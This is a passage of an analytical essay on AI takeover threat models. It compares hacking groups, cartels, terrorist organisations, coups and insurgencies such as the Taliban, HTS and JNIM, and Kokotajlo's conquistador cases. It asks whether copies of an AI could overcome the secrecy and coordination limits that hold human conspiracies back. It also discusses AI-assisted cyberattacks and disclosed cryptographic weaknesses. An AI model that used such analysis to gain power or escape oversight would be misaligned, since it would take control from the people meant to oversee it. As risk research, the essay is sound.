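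So far, AI seems to have made attacks more capable overall without removing the trade-off between speed, intensity and control, which is compatible with Maschmeyer's theory. But the theory is about relative gains and sets no limit on how capable an attacker can become. A much more skilled attacker might still face the trade-off, yet carry out attacks that are fast, intense and controlled enough for its purpose.

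AI may also weaken the fear of retaliation. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. The noisy attack that Google found is evidence against the claim about detection. It supports the claim about punishment, though, because analysts had only Russian-language comments in the code to go on and did not name a group or a state. Investigators used to treat great skill as a sign of state backing, but that sign is becoming less reliable. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, reports that AI has removed state hackers' skill advantage, and gives the example of Chinese undergraduates who ran an operation producing attack tools.

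In the earlier calculation, if the chance of identification fell from 50 to 10 per cent, an operation would have to be worth only $1 billion, instead of $5 billion, to justify the risk. More states would then find large-scale sabotage worthwhile, but anonymity would still be of limited use to anyone who wanted to govern the victim afterwards.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

Most attacks exploit a flaw in one product or one organisation. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that each had independently discovered potentially much broader weaknesses while testing unreleased models. These were in part of the cryptography on which internet security depends. The weaknesses are mathematical and have existed for as long as the cryptographic methods themselves.

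For decades, hacking units and their code-breaking colleagues have had good reason to look for such weaknesses. Either they missed them or they kept them secret. If they missed them, the failures of human hackers are poor evidence of how strong these defences were, because the attackers lacked knowledge that AI systems have now supplied. That would support the part of the low-bar claim about unguarded points.

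A general weakness of this kind could also change the trilemma more than faster hacking does. Attackers spend much of their time studying individual targets, and a flaw shared by many systems would reduce that work for all of them at once. Cryptography also lets people and computers check who sent an instruction. An attacker who could forge the sender's identity would come closer to giving orders than Sandworm ever did, but the companies have not disclosed whether these weaknesses would allow such forgery.

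Defenders seem to have had a head start. The two companies reported the weaknesses to the American government, restricted access to the details and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Replacement standards without these weaknesses already exist, and the government has called for a faster move to them. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own move to take several more years but now plan to finish it in the first half of 2027. They also warned that "American labs are not the only research labs", so the head start may be short.

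Forged orders would also work only while people trusted the channel they came through. In 2015, Ukrainian engineers stopped trusting their computers and switched the power back on by hand. A government could similarly fall back on telephones, couriers and face-to-face meetings if it noticed the forgery in time and had kept the means to do so, though this would be slow and very costly.

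## How large and how well coordinated these groups were

According to the scale explanation, past attackers failed because none was both large and well coordinated. Coordination is harder to measure than size, but some of these groups kept surprisingly thorough records, many of which their enemies have captured.

### Members and money

*Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico* (Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope, 2023) estimates that Mexico's cartels had between 160,000 and 185,000 members in 2022. The estimate comes from a model of how recruitment, arrests and fighting changed the size of each cartel, based on a decade of data on homicides, missing persons and imprisonment. For comparison, *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) puts the staff of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on electronic communications, at 30,000,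 a figure that includes many people who are not hackers.

| Organisation | People | World population per member |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All Mexican cartels | 175,000 | 46,000 |
| Jalisco New Generation Cartel | 31,000 | 260,000 |
| NSA | 30,000 | 270,000 |
| Sinaloa Cartel | 16,000 | 510,000 |
| Nueva Familia Michoacana | 11,000 | 740,000 |

Mexico's cartels, in the top row, are not really one organisation, since they fight one another and two-thirds of their members belong to none of the three largest. Most terrorist groups have fewer than 100 members. The several hundred million AI copies in Karnofsky's scenario would outnumber all of Mexico's cartel members by more than a thousand to one.

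The cartels also lose people quickly. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues calculate that the cartels must recruit between 350 and 370 people a week to avoid collapse. That is at least 18,000 a year, or about a tenth of their membership, so they always have many newcomers whom other members have had little time to judge.

Their income is harder to estimate. When the army ambushed the Jalisco cartel's leader in February 2026, the authorities allegedly found pay logs in his cabin. According to Small Wars Journal's *The Math Behind Cartel Recruitment in Mexico* (2026), low-level members earned as little as $140 a week, still at least 50 per cent more than the minimum wage. If all 175,000 cartel members earned only that, their wages would total about $1.3 billion a year.

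Al-Qaeda in Iraq was much poorer. Mahajan's *Financial Records of al-Qa'ida in Iraq* reports that it took in $4.3 million between June 2005 and May 2006. The records cover the western province of Anbar, where about 700 average households together earned that much in a year. North Korea's hackers took about 350 times that amount from Bybit in one theft.

### What the ratios miss

These comparisons treat all members as equally useful. Aum Shinrikyo had about as many followers in Russia as the Jalisco cartel has members, but those followers gave the cult no power over the Russian state.

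They also leave out leverage, the ability of a small force to have a large effect. An al-Qaeda magazine put the cost of a 2010 plot against cargo aircraft at $4,200, and three-quarters of terrorist attacks and plots in Europe cost less than $10,000, according to *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*. Prieto-Curiel estimates that violence costs Mexico 18 to 20 per cent of its GDP, which must be many times what the cartels spend on violence.

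The examples above mostly show groups doing damage, while Anbar better shows how a group with few resources can influence what people do. In late 2005, tribal leaders there formed a council to fight al-Qaeda in Iraq. By the end of January 2006, al-Qaeda in Iraq had killed more than half of the council's leaders, and it then absorbed many of the nationalist insurgents who had opposed it. RAND recounts that American military intelligence officers judged the group to have more control over the daily life of an ordinary Sunni in Anbar than either the Iraqi government or the American-led forces. The group gained this control with an income equal to that of a few hundred households, in a province full of foreign troops.

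Surprise matters for a similar reason. A ratio compares the attacker's strength with everything the world could eventually send, but at the start the attacker faces only whoever is nearby and ready. The sheikhs of Anbar had more men than their killers did, but the killers could target the sheikhs one at a time.

A group with a low ratio may therefore still have had a chance, but it probably needed to win quickly or stay hidden until it was stronger, and hiding makes an organisation harder to run.

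### The security-efficiency trade-off

In his book *The Terrorist's Dilemma*, the political scientist Jacob Shapiro argues that terrorist leaders cannot both fully control their members and keep them hidden. A review by Marone (2014) distinguishes two problems that secrecy causes. Financially, leaders who cannot check how members spend money lose some of it to waste. Tactically, leaders who cannot supervise members lose control over whom those members attack. Here, the term "security-efficiency trade-off" refers to both problems.

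A leader in hiding cannot plan every attack, raise all the money and interview every recruit, so he has to delegate to people who have their own interests. In the late 1990s al-Qaeda's military commander, Abu Hafs al-Masri, gave an explosives expert 75,000 rupees for his family's trip to Egypt. The expert booked tickets for 40,000, kept the rest and said that he was entitled to it. Abu Hafs complained in writing and added that the man had not given the accountant his voucher.

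Other members do more than their leaders want. *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro, 2008) gives three reasons why the people who carry out attacks often favour more violence. People who are good at violence tend to like it, attackers know less than their leaders about its political effects, and life in a small, isolated cell can make action seem valuable for its own sake. In 2005 the leaders of al-Qaeda in Iraq told a cell in Ramadi to be more careful about whom it killed, or "people will start fighting us in the streets".

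Leaders can reduce such mistakes by explaining what they want, but every message gives the police another chance to find a member of the group. Shapiro models this choice mathematically. As a simplified example, suppose that an operative without instructions picks a target worth 40 points to the leader and succeeds 60 per cent of the time, for an expected value of 24. With instructions, he picks a target worth 70, but the extra contact cuts his chance of success to 40 per cent. The expected value is now 28, so the leader should send the message. If closer surveillance cut the chance to 30 per cent, the expected value would be only 21, and the leader would do better to say nothing.

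Leaders can also check up on people afterwards, which usually means keeping records. In *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations*, Shapiro and Siegel (2012) explain why this can be sensible despite the apparent risk to an organisation that police are hunting. Only a track record helps a leader tell whether an attack failed because of laziness or bad luck. Recruits are scarce, so leaders need punishments milder than expulsion, and these work only if somebody remembers who did what. Leaders often die or go to prison, so written records are more reliable than any one person's memory.

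A group can be badly damaged when its records are captured. In 1986 French police found a large cache of documents belonging to the Basque separatist group ETA in a chair factory, and used them in a series of damaging raids. The following year they arrested one of ETA's top leaders, who was carrying a chart of the group's structure.

Shapiro and Siegel read 90 memoirs by former members of terrorist groups, from the 1880s onwards, to find out how common these problems are. Fifty-seven described serious conflicts between what leaders wanted and what members did, and 25 mentioned records or other monitoring that put the group's security at risk. The second figure is probably too low, because people rarely write about routine paperwork in their memoirs. The sample also covers only groups with members who survived and wanted to write, and it includes few Islamists.

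The trade-off is weaker for some groups than for others. Marone lists four conditions that matter:

- how far members and leaders disagree;
- how selective the violence has to be;
- how uncertain members are about which attacks help the cause;
- how hard the government is looking for them.

A group that wants to rule is at a disadvantage on the second, because it needs the people it is fighting over to survive and the institutions to keep working.

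Al-Qaeda before 2001 did well on the last condition because the Taliban let it train and meet in Afghanistan. Shapiro calls the organisation behind the September 11 attacks "the exception that proves the rule", according to Social Science Space's *Book Review* (2015). He argues that groups can no longer operate with that much security, so they cannot carry out attacks on the same scale.

### Al-Qaeda in Iraq's accounts

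In March 2007 tribal fighters raided a house in Anbar and found a hard drive with about 1,200 files from al-Qaeda in Iraq's provincial administration. Two months earlier, US Marines had found nine more of the group's documents in a ditch. RAND could therefore study the secret organisation closely through its own records.

The group was organized rather like a company with regional branches. It divided Anbar into six sectors and had departments for military, medical, legal and media work, and for "spoils". An administrator collected money from the sectors, much of it from extortion and from selling stolen cars and generators, and sent it to the sectors that needed it. He usually had only enough cash to last about two weeks.

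To see what the money bought, RAND compared the number of attacks in each sector every week with the sums the administrator had sent there that week and in the four weeks before. The calculation allowed for lasting differences between sectors, gradual trends and events that affected the whole province. Each additional $1,000 went with 0.366 more attacks, so the cost of one additional attack was

$1,000 / 0.366 = $2,732

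The materials for a roadside bomb cost $25 to $30, so the same money could have bought materials for about 90 bombs. Most of the money must have gone to other things, such as wages, safe houses, transport, and support for the families of dead and imprisoned members.

The exact figure is very uncertain. Two simpler calculations gave $1,015 and $1,233. RAND's strictest tests, which allowed for separate events in each sector, gave $6,329 and $15,151, and in those tests the link between money and attacks was no longer statistically significant. RAND also counted every attack in Anbar as the work of al-Qaeda in Iraq, although other groups were fighting there, and left out money that the sectors raised and spent themselves. Both choices make attacks look cheaper than they were. The administrator may also have sent more money where he expected more fighting, in which case the money did not cause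 all the extra attacks.

The gap between $30 and $2,700 is not all due to secrecy, since an army also spends far more on wages than on bullets. Theft by members is probably not the main explanation either. Members' households received an average of $1,331 a year from the group, compared with $6,177 for an ordinary household in Anbar, and members were 48 times as likely to die violently. People who mainly wanted money could have done better almost anywhere else, unless they were keeping a lot of the loot. But some of the costs do come from being hunted, because the group had to pay for safe houses and support many prisoners' families.

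The accounts end shortly before the group lost most of its power in Anbar. It had angered the tribes by killing their leaders and taking over their smuggling and extortion businesses. In September 2006, 17 sheikhs formed an alliance against it, and the Iraqi government gave one of them command of three army battalions. The sheikhs of Ramadi recruited 4,500 policemen, and more American troops arrived. Attacks on American-led forces in the province fell from 300 to 400 a week to almost none by spring 2007.

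People started fighting the group in the streets, as its leaders had feared. Better control of the cell in Ramadi might not have prevented this, because the murder of tribal leaders seems to have been deliberate policy. If so, the group failed more in strategy than in coordination, because it used its leverage on people who could unite against it.

The group continued to keep records after losing its files. *Foundations of the Islamic State* (Johnston, Shapiro and colleagues, 2016) draws on more than 140 documents, dating from 2005 to 2010, from al-Qaeda in Iraq and its successor, which later became Islamic State.

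### Splits and informers

Leaders and members who disagree can split up, as happened in 136 groups in RAND's database. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) produced at least five splinter groups between the mid-1970s and 2008. In West Germany, the Movement of the 2nd of June robbed several banks in 1975 and then split over how to spend the money.

Better communication can't always prevent this. In 1999 the leader of Jemaah Islamiyah, an Indonesian Islamist group, ordered one of its regional commands to send fighters to the island of Ambon. The command resisted for months. Shapiro reports that the leader and the command had the same information about the violence there, but the command's members saw it as a political quarrel between locals and migrants, not a religious war. Five years later, the head of a breakaway faction asked a commander in the main group for men, money and explosives. The commander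 refused, saying he had "a different understanding of jihad".

An unhappy member can also talk to the police, and fear of this harms the group even when nobody has talked. A memoir of life in an Algerian Islamist group describes the killing of a fund-raiser called Djamel. His killers claimed he was an informer, but other members believed the killers had been stealing from him and wanted to hide it. In a legal organisation, somebody could have checked the accounts and asked Djamel about the missing money.

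The IRA found a partial solution. Between 1976 and 1979 it moved its fighters into small cells, set up a squad to look for informers and trained members to resist interrogation. Marone notes that these changes made it more secure and more efficient without much loss of control, which seems to contradict Shapiro's theory. Shapiro replies that the IRA had adopted new organisational methods, and that terrorists rarely innovate in this way. Marone is not fully convinced, and asks whether the trade-off is less rigid than Shapiro thinks. The case at least suggests that a badly run group can improve on both sides of the trade-off before it has to choose between them.

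### A model of how secrets leak

How much does the risk of exposure grow with size? Grimes, a physicist, built a simple model to test whether large conspiracies could last. Suppose that N people know a secret and that each has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in any year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes uses this as a constant yearly rate of failure, so the chance of exposure within t years is

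L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

Grimes's original paper made a mistake about groups that shrink over time. Robbins (2017) noticed in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that some of Grimes's curves eventually fell, which would mean that an exposed secret could become secret again. Grimes (2016) fixed this in *Correction* by adding up the changing rate over the years. The formula for a group of constant size stayed the same, and Grimes (2021) uses it again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

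To estimate p, Grimes took three secrets that had come out and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 per cent by the time each one did. The NSA's internet surveillance programme PRISM gave the lowest rate, 4.09 in a million per person per year. The US government's Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated, gave nearly the same rate. A scandal over unreliable forensic evidence at the FBI gave 245 in a million.

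At the lowest rate, 1,000 insiders have a yearly failure rate of 0.0041. The five-year total is 0.0204, for which the formula gives a 2 per cent chance of exposure. For 30,000 insiders, the yearly rate is 0.115 and the five-year total is 0.577, which gives a 44 per cent chance of exposure.

| Insiders | Exposed within five years, lowest rate | Exposed within five years, highest rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
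| 100 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 99% |
| 30,000 | 44% | 99% |

The two columns are so far apart that the model is little help in judging whether a plot with 1,000 members is safe from exposure. The 44 per cent figure is also close to circular, because Grimes got the lowest rate by assuming that 30,000 NSA staff had a 50 per cent chance of exposure after six years, which guaranteed a slightly lower chance after five.

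Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, further argues that the sample contains only secrets that came out, which makes exposure look more likely than it is. Grimes also counted whole workforces as insiders, when perhaps only a small fraction knew the secret. This has the opposite effect, because it makes each person look more discreet than they were. Nobody knows which error is larger. Hagen also disputes the assumption that a single leak is enough to make a conspiracy fail. A telephone technician revealed in 2006 that his company was helping the NSA collect huge amounts of data, but little changed until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013.

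The formula also understates the risk for very large groups, because its yearly failure rate can never exceed 1, however many people know. If each of a million insiders talks at the lowest rate, the probability that all of them keep quiet for a year is only about 2 per cent, but the formula gives the secret a 37 per cent chance of lasting that long.

Grimes's model also leaves out discovery by outsiders. That may be reasonable for a government programme, but police look for cartels and terrorist cells, pay informers and question prisoners. The risk to these groups should therefore grow faster with size than Grimes's lowest rate implies. The model is useful mainly for showing that risk rises with the number of insiders, which follows if each additional insider might talk and hardly depends on the exact numbers.

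### Whether size and secrecy conflict

A group can reduce this risk by telling fewer people. If only 300 members of a 30,000-strong organisation know its real aim, rather than all of them, the risk of exposure in five years falls from 44 per cent to 0.6 per cent at Grimes's lowest leak rate. Governments routinely divide up secret work in this way.

But the other 29,700 then have to act on orders whose purpose they don't understand, and Shapiro expects people in that position to choose the wrong targets. They also have not agreed to the plan. A clerk may rent warehouses for years without asking why, but soldiers ordered to arrest the cabinet will realise what they are part of, and some will refuse. Dividing up the secret therefore delays part of the problem until the leaders most need obedience.

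Government agencies are the best evidence that a large organisation can keep secrets. The NSA kept PRISM from the public for five or six years. But it had legal protection, regular salaries and a state that would prosecute anyone who talked, and it did not need to hide from its own police. Al-Qaeda had some of these advantages in Afghanistan until the US-led invasion in 2001. A friendly government can give a group this kind of protection, but other governments then know where to find it.

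Cartels mostly rely on bribes and threats instead of hiding, so everyone knows they are dangerous, and they would have trouble surprising the state with a bid for power.

Size and secrecy seem to conflict for any human group that its own government is trying to destroy. The conflict varies in severity, and the IRA's reorganisation shows that a group can ease it. But no cartel or terrorist group discussed so far has been very large, well hidden and closely controlled at the same time.

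This is partly why the scale explanation has never been properly tested. But large groups struggle to stay secret because their members disagree, steal and talk, and copies of a single AI system might do less of each.

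## When small forces did take over a country

A group does not have to be very large to capture a government. Soldiers have done it more than 200 times since 1950, often with a small part of the army, and two insurgent movements have taken capitals this decade as the defending armies collapsed. These cases are the best evidence that the threshold for seizing power is low, at least in single countries.

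### Coups since 1950

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, found 457 coup attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 (49.7 per cent) succeeded. Terrorist groups succeed far less often. The success rate of coups was close to half in every region except Europe, which had only 12 attempts. The worldwide total has since passed 490, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026), and about half of all attempts have succeeded.

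Powell and Thyne's definitions slightly inflate the success rate. They count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for seven days, a modest standard, though the Soviet hardliners who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 did not meet it. They also leave out plots that never led to an open attempt, partly because governments invent plots to justify repression, so real conspiracies that the police broke up are not counted as failures. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, another dataset, which runs from 1945 to early 2026, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is 54 per cent if the conspiracies are left out and 41 per cent if they are counted as failures.

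Plotters also choose their moment. Suppose that an officer would gain B from a successful coup and lose C, perhaps his life, in a failed one. If the chance of success is p, he should act only if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

If B and C are about equal, an officer needs a better than even chance of success to justify attempting a coup. Officers with worse odds mostly don't try, so they don't appear in the data. The success rate of about half therefore describes coups that insiders thought they could win, and a randomly chosen colonel would do much worse. Still, enough officers thought they could win to produce seven or eight attempts a year.

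Coups remain common in Africa. An elite military unit seized power in Madagascar in October 2025, according to Intelpoint's *While Sudan records the highest coup attempts in Africa (18)*. ADF Magazine reports that soldiers overthrew the government of Guinea-Bissau late that year, and that an attempt in Benin failed after regional forces and the Nigerian air force intervened. Powell and Thyne's project page lists another attempt, in Niger on 29 August 2026. The government defeated it, according to Black Agenda Report's *Niger Thwarts Attempted Coup Amid Ongoing Threats* (2026).

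### Why a few units can be enough

Powell and Thyne count only attempts by soldiers or other members of the state's own elite. They removed from their data 153 events that were insurgent fighting and 18 carried out by foreign governments or mercenaries. The 49.7 per cent is therefore a success rate for insiders. They take over the top of an existing state, whose tax office and police carry on under new orders, so they don't need to build an organisation that can run the country.

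The plotters still need the rest of the army to go along. In an army with 100 commanders, for example, five might be in the plot while the other 95 mainly want to end up on the winning side. If the 95 expect one another to stay loyal to the president, they all stay loyal and the plot fails. The same five plotters, with the same weapons, succeed if the 95 expect one another to accept the new rulers. Plotters therefore try to capture the president and the television station early, to make it look as if the matter is already settled.

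High office is little help when the other commanders don't go along. Mamadou Dia, the prime minister of Senegal, tried to take full power in 1962 and failed because he could not win support throughout the military.

Coups are strong evidence that a small group can take control of a state, but only if some of its members hold positions that cartels, terrorists and foreign hackers usually lack. Coup plotters already have people who obey them, unlike the hackers who broke into Equifax.

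### Afghanistan in 2021 and Syria in 2024

Insurgents start outside the chain of command, so they have to defeat the army or persuade it to stop fighting. In July 2021 President Joe Biden contrasted 300,000 Afghan troops with about 75,000 Taliban. The first number was too high because many Afghan soldiers and police existed only on the payroll. Even so, the government may have had the larger force, and it had an air force. The Taliban captured their first provincial capital on 6 August and entered Kabul on 15 August.

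Those nine days followed more than a year of preparation. Karr, in *Is Mali the Next Afghanistan, Syria, or Somalia?*, writes that the Taliban took control of important roads in 2020 and 2021, leaving many government outposts with only occasional supplies by air. The Taliban then used tribal elders to negotiate surrenders, and filled social media with pictures of their conquests and warnings to anyone who held out. Each surrender gave them more weapons, revenue and people for the next advance.

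The Taliban had long had sanctuary in Pakistan, but the change that mattered most was the Afghan government's loss of American support. The United States agreed in February 2020 to withdraw, and the contractors who had kept much of the Afghan air force flying were leaving too. Soldiers at outposts supplied by air had good reason to wonder how long the supplies would last.

Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the former al-Qaeda affiliate that led the capture of Damascus, was smaller than the Taliban. Estimates for 2024 range from about 10,000 to 30,000 fighters, not counting its allies, while President Bashar al-Assad's armed forces had well over 100,000 members on paper. HTS launched its offensive on 27 November, and Assad fled on 8 December.

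HTS had already governed much of Idlib, in north-west Syria, for years, and its checkpoints there brought in millions of dollars a month. From 2018 it negotiated with local Christian leaders, returned property taken from Christians and let them hold public holiday prayers. During the 2024 offensive it contacted leaders of minority communities before its fighters arrived, so that it could enter new areas with little force.

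Foreign support had also shifted in favour of HTS. It had a working relationship with Turkey, which kept troops in Syria's north-west. Assad had survived the earlier years of the civil war with help from Russia, Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah, but by late 2024 Russia was busy in Ukraine and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah.

In both collapses, each surrender made others more likely. A garrison may hold out if it expects relief, but it has little reason to keep fighting once it has watched its neighbours surrender. The soldiers faced much the same choice as the commanders in a coup, except that they made it across a whole country over days or weeks. Neither case is therefore much evidence of what HTS or the Taliban could have done against an army that kept fighting.

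### Mali's fuel blockade and the April offensive

In Mali, the army is still fighting a small insurgent group, and the outcome is undecided. The group, Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), is al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. It formed in 2017 when four groups merged. It is commonly estimated to have about 6,000 fighters, but the number is uncertain, and some of them are in Burkina Faso and Niger.

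On 3 September 2025 JNIM declared a fuel blockade. Mali imports 95 per cent of its fuel by road, and the group began attacking tankers on the highways to Bamako, the capital. allAfrica's *Mali* (2026) cites estimates that JNIM destroyed more than 300 tankers over the following year. In the worst months, schools closed and people in Bamako queued for hours at filling stations.

The blockade had eased somewhat by early 2026. Then, on 25 April, JNIM and the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a northern separatist movement, attacked Bamako and four other towns and killed the defence minister, Sadio Camara. Five days later JNIM blockaded the western roads into the capital (allAfrica, 2026). The authorities arrested several serving soldiers afterwards, so the attackers may have had help from inside the army. In July the two groups ambushed a military convoy and killed or captured dozens of soldiers,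 according to ABC News' *What to know about the conflict in Mali* (2026). JNIM also captured the northern town of Kidal, and *Mali's Conflict is Nearing Crisis Point. Here's What Comes Next* (Wójcik, 2026) describes the government and its Russian backers as close to the brink.

They had not gone over it by early December. Between 13 and 19 November, 1,277 tankers carried about 58 million litres of fuel into the country, according to official figures in Journal du Mali's *Carburant : Bandiagara en rupture malgré les arrivages nationaux* (2026). JNIM is thought to have destroyed about a quarter as many tankers in a year. Burning tankers therefore does less harm than the fear of attack, which forces the army to escort so much of the traffic. In September, more than 900 tankers entered Bamako in a single protected convoy. By then the capital had fuel and electricity, although supplies elsewhere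 were erratic, according to allAfrica. The region of Bandiagara ran short even during that week in November.

The fighting continues across much of the country. In September, JNIM attacked a post on the edge of Bamako and a drone base at Sévaré within 24 hours. At the end of November, it began blockading the town of Tonka and said it had briefly taken a military post at the Djenné crossroads. Malian and Russian troops remained in Tonka, and the army responded with air strikes. By October, 2,444 schools were closed, up from 1,800 in 2024, according to allAfrica.

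JNIM is also trying to govern. In the village of Poutchi its members tax crops and cattle and give food and medicine to the poor, according to Arab News' *Al Qaeda-linked militants curb their brutality in seized Malian territory* (2026). Five years earlier they had threatened to cut the throat of anyone there who questioned their version of Islam. But the change is incomplete. Local sources told Radio France Internationale in late November that an imam near Banamba had been shot for refusing to pay.

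Mali also allows a comparison between insiders and outsiders in the same state. In August 2020 a group of army officers overthrew the president within a day. JNIM has fought the Malian army since 2017 and can reach the outskirts of the capital, but has not taken it.

### Why analysts doubted that Bamako would fall

Karr was writing before the April offensive but after the blockade had led several governments to tell their citizens to leave. He thought a takeover like the Taliban's was highly unlikely in the short to medium term, though possible later. He expected Mali to become more like Somalia, where the government holds most of the towns and the jihadist group al-Shabaab controls or contests much of the surrounding countryside.

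JNIM had copied much of what worked in Afghanistan. It cut roads and made what local leaders called "survival pacts", in which a besieged town accepted Islamic law and stopped cooperating with the army in return for an end to the siege. Karr counts 15 such pacts in Mali in 2025. But they were mostly with villages, towns and militias, whereas many of the Taliban's deals were with government soldiers. A pact with a village frees JNIM's fighters to go elsewhere, but it doesn't give them the army's weapons or make the next garrison wonder whether its own commander has switched sides.

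JNIM also has no state behind it. HTS broke with al-Qaeda and worked with Turkey, but JNIM has stayed loyal to al-Qaeda and expanded into neighbouring countries, which has left it without a comparable partner. Leaving al-Qaeda might improve JNIM's foreign relations but weaken it internally, because the shared name helps hold together a decentralised group with members from many peoples and countries. Nasrullah (2026) also rejects the comparison with HTS in *Victory for al-Qaeda’s Affiliate in Mali Would be a Catastrophe*.

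JNIM also faces difficulties with its allies and rivals. The FLA wants independence for the north, and its spokesman calls its alliance with JNIM "a form of tactical coordination". Islamic State's branch in the Sahel competes with JNIM for territory.

Holding Bamako could be harder than entering it. Military planners often estimate that controlling a hostile population takes about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 people. Bamako has more than three million inhabitants, so by this rule JNIM would need at least 60,000, ten times its estimated strength. The rule is crude, and it assumes that residents resist and that the existing police stop working. HTS took over Damascus with far fewer fighters than the rule would require, but it arrived with a working administration and a record of deals with minorities. JNIM has less of either.

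The April attacks showed more strength than Karr's forecast might have suggested, but the forecast has held so far. The army has had help from Turkish drones and about 1,000 Russians of the Africa Corps, who mainly escort convoys and protect the regime. Neither side can break the other's hold on the roads. *JNIM* (Garofalo, 2026) still describes the group as a persistent threat to state authority in Mali and Burkina Faso. Fifteen months of blockade is also a short time compared with the almost 20 years the Taliban needed.

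### Kokotajlo's argument from the conquistadors

The most extreme cases of small forces winning are much older. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo collected three of them in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He was responding to the claim that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. One version of that claim is that China is far more capable than any single person and still can't conquer the world, so an AI would have to be far more capable than China.

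Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. He captured the emperor and beat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, but the Aztecs then drove him out of their capital, killing many of his men. He came back in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, and took the city.

Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He invited the emperor to a meeting, ambushed his retinue and took him hostage. The imperial forces nearby held back, probably in part because they feared for the emperor's life. Pizarro gave orders through his prisoner for months, then killed him and ruled through puppet rulers.

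Afonso de Albuquerque sought trade rather than an empire. Between 1506 and 1513, he seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about 1,000 men and sometimes against enemies who had more cannon.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with somewhat better technology and strategy can sometimes conquer a large region quickly, even if the force knows little about the place and is divided by infighting. Kokotajlo's later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The attacker offers a Schelling point, meaning an option people choose because they expect others to choose it too. Each victory brings in allies for the next battle, so the attacker never has to fight everyone at once. This account fits the 95 undecided commanders and the Afghan garrisons well.

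Kokotajlo's three cases can't show how often such ventures succeeded, because he was looking for successes. If they were a fair sample, three victories without a defeat would put a lower bound on the success rate of 0.05^(1/3), or 37 per cent, using the earlier formula for failures with successes instead. After reading about Cortés and Pizarro, he did predict that there would be a third case from the same period, and he found Afonso within about 20 minutes, which is mild evidence of a real pattern. When someone asked him how many similar ventures had failed, he recalled perhaps six to twelve expeditions that wandered around the Americas and starved without finding much, and said that he did not know the answer for the rest of the world.

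### Disease, local allies and home support

The most common objection is that the conquest of the Americas was due to disease. By some estimates, European illnesses eventually killed as much as 90 to 95 per cent of the native population. One critic adds that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs. The critic attributes this to Africans' immunity to the diseases Europeans carried.

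Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had captured their emperor and allied with the Tlaxcalans, the Aztecs' old enemies. He also recalls that the early epidemics killed closer to half the population than to nine-tenths. The capital had about a thousand times as many troops as Cortés landed with, so even if disease had killed nine in ten of them at the start, the rest would still have outnumbered his force by about 100 to one. He adds that, as far as he knows, the Black Death did not let small bands of adventurers take over European kingdoms.

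These replies are good for Mexico but weaker for Peru. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and many other leaders before Pizarro arrived, and two of the emperor's sons then fought a civil war over the succession. A count of survivors leaves out most of that damage, because a state can keep half its people and still lose the chain of command that let them fight effectively. Kokotajlo at first accepted a caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three long histories of the subject.

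Cortés's local allies also cast doubt on whether a small force conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo himself estimates that Cortés's army was 98 per cent native, so the force that took the Aztec capital was about as large as the one defending it. Mexico contained many peoples who were hostile to one another, and some had wanted to be rid of the Aztecs long before the Spanish arrived. To them, the war may have looked like a rebellion with useful foreign help. The Spanish also left most native power structures in place for years and collected the tribute that people were already paying.

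Kokotajlo accepts most of this and considers it his main point, since a small force wins by finding allies. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled the whole region. I think he is right about that, but his argument then applies only where many armed people want to overthrow their rulers and can't do it alone. He answers that ordinary civil wars and rebellions supply such people often enough.

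Kokotajlo argues that Spain and Portugal sent only a small part of their strength, so the expeditions were close to private groups defeating states. He concedes that seeming to represent a great power probably helped Cortés and Pizarro get an audience, and that they and Afonso all gained from the promise of reinforcements, which in Cortés's case was a bluff. The argument is weakest for Afonso, who carried out his king's plan with ships and replacements from home. Kokotajlo uses him to show that conquest did not need disease, but he is poor evidence that a small group could succeed without a state's support.

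The last large dispute is about technology. Kokotajlo agrees that it was essential but thinks the gap was modest, and notes that many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. A military historian quoted in reply to his essay thinks native armies were thousands of years behind in military technology and Portuguese warships were almost unbeatable in the Indian Ocean. If the historian is right, the conquests are more like the sudden jump that Nielsen and Bostrom worry about than the success of an ordinary group with a good plan.

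### Whether success rose with scale

| Case | Attackers' own force | Who helped | What the defenders did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical successful coup | Part of the army | Other units, by going along | Mostly accepted the new leaders |
| Taliban, 2021 | About 75,000 | Elders who arranged surrenders | Surrendered or fled |
| HTS, 2024 | 10,000 to 30,000 | Allied factions, community leaders | Surrendered or fled |
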